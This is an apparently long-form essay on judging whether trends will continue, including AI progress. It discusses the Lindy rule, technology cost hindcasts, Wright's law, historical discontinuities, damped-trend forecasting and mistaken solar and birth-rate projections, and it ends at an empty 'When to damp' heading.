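Alexander uses the rule to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. He says they must either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't use the Lindy rule as their default. This is a fair demand on people who offer only the slogan, but the rule doesn't favour their opponents as much as he implies. Suppose the alarming level is ten years away at the present rate. Under the rule, the trend has a 7/17, or 41%, chance of lasting that long,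 so anyone confident that AI will get there must also explain why. If the level is five years away, the chance is 58%. The rule also counts any change as the end of the trend, including a speed-up that would make AI reach the level sooner.

### Where to start the clock

Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary and offers 2017 as an alternative. Another of his essays, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists several discoveries from which one could start counting. The table applies the *a* = 1 rule to some of them, and to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

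| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Even chance of lasting until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 11% | 2042 |
| 2012, image-recognition contest | 14 | 13% | 2040 |
| 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, Alexander's main choice | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2022, chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 | 33% | 2030 |
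| 2024, models that reason in steps before answering | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

Each date fits a different description of the trend. The trend is older if we describe it as "computers get better at tasks by some form of deep learning" than if we describe it as "models improve by reasoning for longer". This is Goodman's problem again, because we have to decide which regularity to project before we can say how old it is.

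People who agree on when a trend started can still disagree about the unit of its age. Ord notes that Lindy reasoning can also apply to cumulative quantities, such as the number of people who have bought an album. Suppose that yearly spending on a technology has doubled every year for seven years. The trend has an even chance of lasting seven more years if we measure its age in years, but if we measure it in total spending, the trend has an even chance of lasting until that total doubles, which at this rate takes one year.

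The choice depends on what is likely to end the trend. If the likely cause can come at any time, such as a change of taste or government, years are a sensible measure. If the trend is more likely to end because money or raw materials run out, the risk grows with the amount used. Ord finds that uncertainty about the size of a risk still produces a Lindy effect when the risk rises as a power of age, but not when it rises exponentially. If the risk doubles whenever spending does, his equations imply that an old trend has a median remaining life of about one doubling time, however old it is. That estimate would be too short for a technology that keeps getting cheaper to make or keeps earning more for its backers, because then the risk needn't rise with spending.

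### Random moments and long streaks

Gott's argument requires the forecaster to arrive at a random moment, so he wouldn't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last. The guests have come to see it begin. People likewise tend to start asking about a trend when it first makes the news or when it seems to falter. The rule underestimates how long trends have left if they tend to make the news early in their lives, and overestimates it if they tend to do so near their peak.

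Forecasters also pick out trends because they have lasted. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, on average one of them gets ten heads in a row. Laplace's rule gives that person an 11/12 chance of another head, but the true chance is 1/2. Anyone who searches thousands of data series for the steadiest growth may likewise find a lucky streak. Caves describes a different effect. Anything found in progress at a random moment probably has a longer total life than is typical of its kind, because long-lived things are in progress more of the time. This effect cancels out once the forecaster knows the thing's age, so it doesn't distort a forecast based on age.

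### Old dogs and the chicken

Caves's main objection is that Gott's reasoning holds only for something of unknown age. Half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, so if we know nothing else about a dog, the odds are even that it is one of them. Once we learn that the dog is twelve, we should compare it with other dogs that reached twelve. Gott's rule still works then only if, before we knew the age, we considered lifespans of 10 to 100 years a tenth as likely as lifespans of 1 to 10, lifespans of 100 to 1,000 a tenth as likely again, and so on, which nobody believes about dogs.

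Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six died before doubling their ages.

Gott replied that the formula applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. Ord shows how both men can be right. If someone guessed, in every year of every dog's life, that the dog would live as long again as it already had, half of the guesses would be too low and half too high. But most of the low guesses would be for puppies and most of the high ones for old dogs. Someone who asks about a particular dog or trend, and knows anything about its kind, already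 knows whether it is young or old for that kind.

The chicken is like the old dogs, because farmers slaughter birds at a typical age. Suppose this farmer kills each bird on a day from 96 to 105, with all ten days equally likely.

| Feedings so far | Chance of no food next day, by Laplace's rule | True chance | Median further feedings, by the Lindy rule | True median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0% | 10 | about 90 |
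| 50 | 2% | 0% | 50 | about 50 |
| 100 | 1% | 20% | 100 | 2 |
| 104 | 1% | 100% | 104 | 0 |

The estimate is right only in the middle of the chicken's life. Before that the chicken overestimates the danger, and afterwards its estimate keeps falling while the danger rises. A trend that is filling a limited market similarly becomes more likely to stop as it gets older, because each year of growth leaves less room for the next.

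A chicken that has no idea whether farmers slaughter birds after ten days, a hundred or a thousand has no better guide than its own age. Caves agrees that the rule is the best bet for anyone who can't identify a time scale. If the chicken learned when a single older bird was slaughtered, it would have a time scale, and it should then use its own age only to work out how close it is to slaughter.

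## How often have trends in technology continued?

A forecaster can learn more from the histories of other technologies than from the age of one trend, much as the chicken could learn more from an older bird than from its own feedings. Costs are easy to compare across technologies, because a 10% fall means the same for a solar panel as for a tonne of plastic. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer, and tested how well someone in the past could have predicted these costs by assuming that each trend would continue.

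They measure how far costs ended up from the extrapolated trend, rather than sorting the trends into those that continued and those that stopped, because few trends do either cleanly. Their method is the hindcast, a forecast for a past date that uses only the data available before it. For example, they use costs up to 1990 to forecast costs in later years, then compare the forecasts with the actual costs.

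Before testing, they dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. For the other 53, they made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the latest six years of data. They chose such a short window because many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, and a short window leaves more years to forecast.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond use the natural logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a steady subtraction. If *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, their model is

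*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is a random shock that differs from year to year. The volatility, *K*, is the typical size of the shocks. For solar modules up to 2013, the drift was −0.10 and the volatility 0.15. The price fell by about 10% a year on average, but in a typical year it was about 15% above or below the level the drift alone would have given.

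Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Unlike deviations from a straight line through the chart, shocks in this model are permanent. Suppose a cost has fallen by a tenth each year and stands at 100. The trend points to 90 next year, but a shortage of materials lifts the cost to 120. A forecaster using the line expects the cost to return to the trend the year after, at 81. One using the random walk expects it to fall by a tenth from 120, to 108. Because shocks last, forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they reach, even if the drift is known exactly. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecast better on average than the line did, especially a few years ahead.

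### How forecast errors grow

The forecast for *T* years ahead is the latest log cost plus *T* times the estimated drift. To compare calm technologies with erratic ones, Farmer and Lafond divide each squared error by the square of the estimated volatility. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes used, the expected value of this normalised error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*T* + *T*²/*m*)

- *T* comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so after *T* years they total *T* × *K*².
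- *T*²/*m* comes from not knowing the true drift. The estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by *T*, which multiplies the variance by *T*².
- (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) allows for the fact that the volatility is an estimate too. It equals 2 for five yearly changes and 1.07 for 33.

The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical size of an error in multiples of one year's volatility.

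| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The terms *T* and *T*²/*m* are equal when the forecast horizon, *T*, equals the length of the record, *m*. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the true rate matters more than future shocks. This resembles the Lindy rule, in which the expected future also depends on the length of the past, but here a long record helps because it gives a better estimate of the rate.

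For a forecast of solar module prices ten years ahead, based on 33 yearly changes, *T* + *T*²/*m* is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0. Multiplying by 1.07 gives 13.9, and multiplying that by the squared volatility, 0.0225, gives 0.31. The square root, 0.56, is the typical error in the natural logarithm of the price, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.75. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the trend implied a price of $0.30 in 2023. An error of typical size would put the actual price at $0.17 or $0.53.

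### What the hindcasts found

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that aren't independent, so that a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. This can happen just because the yearly figures are averages over the year. They added a term that links neighbouring shocks and set its strength to 0.63 to match the observed errors. When they estimated the link from the cost records themselves, they got only about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. The first figure may therefore be higher because the model leaves out something else, such as changes in the drift.

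With this correction, the spread of the errors matches the model well. The typical ten-year error for solar modules rises from a factor of 1.75 to about 2.1, and the 95% range for 2023 runs from 7 cents to $1.29 per watt. For 2030, the middle forecast is 15 cents, with about a 5% chance that modules will cost more than they did in 2013.

Applying the corrected formula to other long records in the paper shows how much the answer varies between technologies.

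| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Middle forecast for ten years later, as a share of the starting cost | 95% range | Chance that the cost is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.7% | 0.07% to 7% | over 99.9% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 1.1% | 0.03% to 43% | 99% |
| Solar modules | 10% | 37% | 9% to 158% | 92% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 82% | 38% to 175% | about 70% |

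Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. A further fall in cost was almost certain for memory chips, but the top of the range was about 1,500 times the bottom. For aluminium, the top was less than five times the bottom, but the cost could easily have risen. The record therefore supports much more confidence in the direction of a fast exponential trend than in its rate, so anyone who asks whether such a trend will "continue" should say which they mean.

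None of these forecasts includes an explicit chance that the trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond see several clear breaks in their data, but they neither model nor remove them, so the forecast errors include any that the breaks caused. They conclude that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. One of their checks supports this, because the errors shrank as the window of past data grew to 16 yearly changes, roughly as expected if the rates were constant. If rates changed often, a short window would have given better forecasts than a long one, because older data would have been misleading. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for a longer test.

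Trends may also slow down. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though up to 11 years ahead the difference could be due to chance.

Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Like the turkey's experience, those records stop just before a shock. The oil price rises of 1973 made the raw material of most plastics far more expensive, so the hindcasts can't include the error a forecaster would have made in 1972 by projecting the price of polyethylene from its steady record.

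### The technologies that did not get cheaper

The 13 dropped technologies include petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas pipelines. Most got slightly cheaper, but too slowly or erratically to rule out chance. Two, crude oil and nuclear electricity, got more expensive on average. The cost of power from new American nuclear plants roughly doubled or tripled over the period Farmer and Lafond show.

About one technology in five in the collection therefore shows no clear improvement. Any estimate of whether a new invention will get cheaper needs to include these. The collection probably also overstates how often technologies improve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which uses nearly the same data, warns of a strong sample bias, because the records come from published studies of falling costs. A product that its makers gave up after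 five disappointing years is unlikely to have such a study.

The selection causes a different problem for a forecaster who already sees a cost falling. Farmer and Lafond tested each record for improvement over its full length, including the years they then forecast. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten could fail that test, so the sample would leave out its break in trend. A forecaster in the tenth year could not have known to exclude that technology. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies, but this can't show what the 13 they had excluded would have added.

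It isn't clear that nuclear electricity is an example of projecting a fall in cost for too long. Its cost mostly rose, so a forecaster who projected the trend would often have been right to predict a further rise. It instead illustrates the mistake of assuming that every technology's cost falls.

### Is it time or production that lowers costs?

A trend over time does not explain why a cost falls. The best-known alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If annual production stops growing, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, whereas extrapolating the trend over time predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

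Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and the plain time trend, which they call Moore's law, was close behind. A rule based on yearly production alone did worse over short horizons. Another, which combined Wright's law with the time trend, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. With short and noisy records, an extra parameter often fits the noise.

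Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. Their forecasts from Wright's law used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and were still only slightly more accurate than those from the time trend. Both papers explain the similar accuracy with an observation Devendra Sahal made in 1979. If a cost falls exponentially at rate *μ* and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate *r*, then every doubling of cumulative production takes the same time and brings the same percentage fall in cost. The two rules then fit the record equally well, and the exponent in Wright's law is *μ* ÷ *r*.

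In the later solar data, the natural log of cost falls by an average of 0.121 a year and that of cumulative production rises by 0.318, so the exponent is 0.121/0.318, or 0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2<sup>−0.38</sup>, or 0.77, a fall of 23%. Cumulative production doubles about every 2.2 years at that pace, and the time trend gives the same fall over that period.

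Now suppose that solar production stays at its current yearly level for a decade. After growth of 37% a year, all the modules ever made equal about 3.7 times the latest year's output, so ten more years at that level would multiply the cumulative total by 3.7. Wright's law then predicts that the price will fall by 39%, while the time trend predicts a fall of 70%. The historical record provides little evidence about which is right, because production of nearly all these technologies kept growing exponentially. Simple time trends succeeded during that same period of growth, so their success is weaker evidence about a technology whose market is filling up or whose investors are leaving.

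The record also doesn't show that production *causes* costs to fall. Cheaper goods sell better, so some of the link may come from falling costs raising production, and Lafond and colleagues cite work that found costs falling exponentially where experience had not grown exponentially. A forecaster who accepts Wright's law must still decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that reasonable assumptions about how far learning spreads between regions and designs lead to materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

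### Trend lines against experts

Companies and governments often ask experts for forecasts instead of extrapolating trends. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The middle values of forecasts from Wright's law or a time trend were closer to the actual costs than those of the experts' forecasts, and their ranges included the actual costs more often.

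Both kinds of forecast underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and social pressure had changed energy markets in ways the earlier records couldn't reflect. The trend broke upward, so forecasters who projected the old rate were too cautious. The evidence is narrow, however, because the test covers one period and technologies whose costs are correlated, as co-author Laura Diaz Anadon points out in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. If one set of policies made solar panels, wind turbines and batteries cheaper together, six underestimates are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts slightly overestimated progress at long horizons, so the two studies together don't show that trend forecasts are generally biased in either direction.

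Studies more consistently find that experts are too sure of themselves. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values too often fall outside experts' ranges. Meng and colleagues also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. The direction of experts' mistakes varies. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three, while *Clean technology cost projections* describes many projections for solar power and batteries as too pessimistic.

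Reputation may be part of the reason. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. The random-walk model for solar modules puts the probability of a fall of at least 80% in a decade at about one in five, so an expert whose range excluded one would have been overconfident. Gambhir also thinks prices could stop falling, and lists supply bottlenecks and physical limits on efficiency among the possible causes (Gambhir 2021). Solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, the material in most solar cells, had become much more expensive.

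Experts do better when forecasters ask them about something they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. They then used technologies with similar ratings as a reference class and looked up how fast their costs had fallen. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

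### The search for sudden jumps

An average cost depends on a whole industry, but one engineer can produce a large jump in a record, such as the tallest building or the fastest crossing, with a single achievement. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such jumps to help judge whether AI might advance suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the pyramids to chess programs.

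The researchers measure a jump by how many years later the earlier trend would have reached the new record. They call a jump of at least 100 years "large". They call a jump "robust" if they judge by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from 0.5 to 2, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 in 1945, another 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years. AI Impacts put the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. If we instead treat the earlier progress as linear, at 1.5 units per thousand years, the jump comes to three million years. The size of a jump also depends on which quantity we chart, since the same bombs were not clearly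 an improvement in explosive power per dollar.

Nuclear weapons count as a large jump on either curve, but whether other cases do depends on which curve is chosen. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the navy's ships, used as a proxy for ships in general, fitted hyperbolic growth better. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, here in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the curve, and by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

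The search gave these results:

| | Trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least one jump of 10 years or more | 20 |
| At least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
| At least one jump of 100 years or more that clearly left the past trend | 12 |

Ten events caused all the clear jumps of a century or more. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

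Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had such a jump, but it would be a mistake to give a new trend the same chance. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain a jump, and even offered rewards for suggestions, so the figure is a loose upper bound for technology trends in general. It also counts jumps at any point in the period examined, which for some trends spans thousands of years. On average, a trend had about one clear jump of a century or more per thousand years. That rate is probably too low for modern times, because most of the jumps happened after 1800 and long early periods with poor data pull the average down.

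Measuring jumps in years of progress also hides large jumps in fast trends. If a cost falls by 10% a year, a century of progress divides it by about 38,000. If a quantity doubles every year, ten years of progress multiplies it by 1,024. A jump in a fast trend could therefore change an industry and still count as only two or three years of progress. Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years. In chess, Grace calls progress so smooth that one program four years ahead of the trend stands out. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend had only two years of earlier data.

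Several famous inventions caused no large jump in the trends they affected. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used, and American cotton production was already growing very quickly before Eli Whitney's cotton gin. An invention can matter a great deal without causing a sudden change in the trend if older methods were also improving or if the invention took time to spread.

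### Where the jumps came from

Sixteen of the trends measure a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less clear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Builders usually trade such features against cost and usefulness, so a feature can jump when somebody decides to pay for it. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. It carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city, and Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one. Companies that sell computer memory already compete on its price, so we have less reason to expect that anyone could suddenly halve it just by choosing to.

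New physics produced other jumps. Nuclear weapons release a kind of energy that chemical explosives can't. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 conducted electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, though physicists had thought their theory ruled this out above about 30. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should doubt the old rate as well as the old level. Progress doesn't always stay faster after a jump, however. Nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

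Some jumps happened because a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes gradually got faster and flew further. In 1919, Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic nonstop, averaging about four times the liners' record speed, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in one day after sixteen years of gradual progress in flying.

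Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern more strictly. A missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest plane in the earlier record had crossed at 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to jump ahead by centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Someone who charted only Atlantic crossings would have had no warning, but as Grace notes, someone who also charted the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

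## Should a forecaster flatten a trend by default?

The hindcasts of technology costs projected each trend at its full past rate. Business forecasters often use formulas that assume the trend will fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested a simple one, the damped trend, which shrinks the rate by a fixed fraction at each step. This method has done well in forecasting competitions since. Yet official projections of solar power and birth rates were wrong for years because they flattened trends too early.

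### How damping works

The method starts from the current level of a quantity, its slope (the change per step) and a damping factor *d* between 0 and 1. The forecast *h* steps ahead is

level + slope × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*<sup>*h*</sup>)

If *d* is 1, the forecast is a straight line, and if *d* is 0, it ignores the slope. In between, each step adds less than the one before, and the forecast approaches a limit of level + slope × *d*/(1 − *d*).

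Gardner and McKenzie use exponential smoothing, which updates the level and the slope with each new observation and gives recent observations more weight. They try many values of *d* on the past record and keep the one that gives the smallest squared errors one step ahead. A steady trend therefore gets a *d* near 1, and an erratic trend gets a lower one.

On a logarithmic scale the slope is a growth rate, so damping makes the forecast growth rate decline over time. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and *d* is 0.9. The forecast adds 0.9 of a doubling in the first year, 0.81 in the second and 0.59 in the fifth. The five-year total is 3.69 doublings, or about 13-fold growth instead of 32-fold. Over any horizon, the total stays below 0.9/0.1 = 9 doublings, or 512-fold growth.

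| Years ahead | No damping | *d* = 0.95 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 197 | 58 | 12 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 4,700 | 240 | 15.5 |
| Ceiling | none | 524,288 | 512 | 16 |

The choice of *d* hardly matters over one year, but over twenty years the forecast with *d* = 0.95 is 300 times the forecast with *d* = 0.8. Few people could say which value better describes their expectations.

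One way to choose is to treat *d* as the chance that the trend survives each step. Gardner (2015) explains in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that the trend then lasts *d*/(1 − *d*) more steps on average, which is nine for *d* = 0.9 and one for *d* = 0.5. If the quantity has a 90% chance of keeping its trend each year and stays flat once the trend stops, it has a 59% chance of doubling in all five years, so the most likely result is 32-fold growth. The damped forecast of 13-fold is lower because it averages the number of doublings over all the cases, including those where growth stops early.

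On this reading, damping assumes a constant risk that the trend will end, while the Lindy rule assumes the risk falls as the trend ages. For a ten-year-old trend, Gott's formula gives an average of 10.7 doublings over the next twenty years, compared with 7.9 under damping with *d* = 0.9. Gott's formula also sets no ceiling on the number of doublings.

### What the competitions tested

Most of the evidence for damping comes from competitions started by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. In each one, the competing methods hindcast the last few values of every series. The first competition had 1,001 series: 617 monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. More than half were company or industry sales, and most of the others were macroeconomic or demographic. The forecasts reached 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years ahead.

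Gardner and McKenzie compared their method on these series with its undamped version, which projects a straight line on an ordinary scale. The table gives the errors as percentages of the actual values.

| Steps ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight line | Median error, damped | Median error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
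| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
| All | 16.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Damping cut the mean error by about a tenth but the median by less than a twentieth, which suggests that it helped mainly by avoiding some very large misses. In a sample of 111 series, it helped the monthly and quarterly ones more than the yearly ones. Most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The fitted method damped only about a fifth of those and was about as accurate as the straight line. It damped over 70% of the monthly and quarterly series, which had far more erratic trends, and improved their forecasts.

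A rival system called FORSYS damped every series. Its median errors were good, but some errors were extremely large, and its long-range forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, about four fifths of them came from business, industry, finance or the wider economy. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted their method to all of them and found some damping in 84% when they estimated the starting slope from the first five observations. That fell to 70% when they estimated it from the whole fitted record, and 43% of the yearly series then kept an undamped trend, compared with 21% of the monthly ones.

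Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2006) compares applying the damped trend to every series in the M3 data with using a statistical criterion to pick a model for each series. The damped trend had a smaller average error for yearly series (17.2% against 18.5%) and quarterly series (9.3% against 9.9%), and almost the same error for monthly series. However, the damped trend's error on yearly series grew from 8% one year ahead to 24% six years ahead.

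The Theta method beat the damped trend in M3, but it flattens trends too. As Gardner notes, it amounts to exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. If a quantity doubles every year and the method is applied to its logarithm, halving the slope gives growth of less than sixfold in five years instead of 32-fold, though growth never levels off.

The next competition, M4, had 100,000 series, nearly all yearly, quarterly or monthly, with the same horizons as before. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) drew five principles from the results and earlier research, the first of which is to "dampen trends/growth rates". Their own entry, which used a damped trend, did well on many measures. For M5, a competition in forecasting retail sales, *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that a model based on exponential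 smoothing performed exceptionally well on individual products. This result supports exponential smoothing in general more than it supports damping.

Damping can also help outside forecasting competitions. In the 1980s, the US Navy forecast demand for spare parts with a method that ignored trends. In Gardner's simulation of the Navy's inventory, damping the trend would have let the Navy fill orders just as quickly with 7% less stock, a reduction worth $30 million. Projecting the full trend consistently overestimated demand and would have left the Navy with parts it didn't need.

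The competitions are a limited guide to forecasting a technology for two reasons. Forecasters in M4 could not use knowledge of the subject because, as Castle and colleagues point out, the organisers removed the names of the series and left their dates unknown. The forecasts also reached only a few years ahead. Someone forecasting the price of memory chips knows what she is forecasting, and may need to look much further ahead.

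Second, the 1985 test compared damping with a straight line on an ordinary scale, which rises much more slowly than an exponential projection of the same growth. Straight lines often overshot the series in the competition, so upward exponential projections would have overshot them by more. Probably few of those series grew the way computer memory did. The test is a good reason to distrust an exponential projection of ordinary company sales, but it provides little evidence about quantities that have grown exponentially for decades.

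### Why it helps to shrink a noisy slope

Flattening can improve a forecast even if the true trend never changes, because the forecaster sees only an estimate of it. Suppose a quantity really grows by *b* percentage points a year and the estimate is typically off by *s* points in either direction. If the forecaster multiplies her estimate by *k*, her average squared error in the growth rate is

(1 − *k*)² × *b*² + *k*² × *s*²

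The first part comes from the real growth she has cut, and the second from the noise she has kept. The sum is smallest when *k* = *b*²/(*b*² + *s*²).

When growth and the typical error are both 5 points, the best *k* is one half, which halves the average squared error. When growth is 40 points and the typical error is still 5, the best *k* is 0.985, and a forecaster who halved the trend would typically be wrong by about 20 points a year instead of 5. Solar module prices fell by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. For that trend, the formula gives a *k* of 0.94 with 33 yearly changes on record and 0.69 with only five.

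Nobody knows *b* exactly, but a forecaster can judge its usual size from similar series. The argument supports cutting the whole trend by a fixed proportion, much as Theta does. She has reason to cut it more with each further year, as the damped trend does, only if the rate itself may change.

### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes long-range scenarios for the world's energy supply in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with the solar capacity actually installed. In edition after edition, the outlook showed yearly installations levelling off or dipping slightly from their latest figure. Installations kept growing, and the next edition started a new flat line from the higher level.

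Holding a growing trend flat produces a much larger error than ordinary damping. Suppose yearly installations grow by 37% a year, the average growth rate of cumulative solar module production in the cost records described earlier. After five years, a forecast that holds installations at their latest level is too low by a factor of 4.8, while a damped trend with *d* = 0.9 is too low by a factor of 1.5. The flat forecasts are equivalent to setting *d* to zero, so their errors are strong evidence against ignoring a trend but much weaker evidence against damping it a little.

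The agency says that these scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario shows what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or announced, so it can fall short because governments later do more. This is a fair defence of a single edition, but a less convincing one for a long series. Cheaper modules attract buyers without any new policy, so even a scenario with fixed policies depends on a good projection of costs. And if governments have strengthened their support for solar power nearly every year, a forecaster should expect them to do so again. An investor who read the central scenario as the IEA's best guess would have underestimated the growth of solar power every year.

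### Birth rates in the United Nations projections

The United Nations can't use that defence for its main population projection, the medium one, because it is meant as a central estimate, the median of many simulated futures. Alexander's post shows the same pattern here as for solar power. In several countries where the birth rate was falling steadily, each new projection showed the fall slowing from about the date of publication, but the rate kept falling as before. When he wrote in May 2026, Colombia's and Chile's rates were still falling, though South Korea's had perhaps levelled off in 2025.

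Demographers have a good reason to expect a levelling-off, since a birth rate can't fall below zero. If women have 1.5 children on average and the figure drops by 0.05 a year, it would reach zero in thirty years. The fall must slow before then, but it could start slowing next year or in fifteen years. While the fall continues at this rate, a forecaster who assumes in each edition that it has just stopped will overestimate the birth rate ten years ahead by 0.5 children per woman. If South Korea's levelling-off lasts, it will make the latest projection look better, but it came at a lower birth rate than earlier projections allowed for.

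Population forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, cite a 1950 review that found population forecasts relied too much on recent trends. They also describe a model that predicted rising fertility when its users gave it five years of data and falling fertility when they gave it thirty. In that case, the cautious choice would have been to bend the recent rise towards the long decline. Flattening the long decline would not obviously have been more cautious.

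Solar power and birth rates also can't show how often flattening fails, because Alexander chose them for a "Hall of Fame" of trends that people had wrongly expected to level off. Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes* (1989) reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Gardner reports that Schnaars, by contrast, concluded that business forecasts were mostly too high and that projections of accelerating growth produced the largest errors.

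### When to damp

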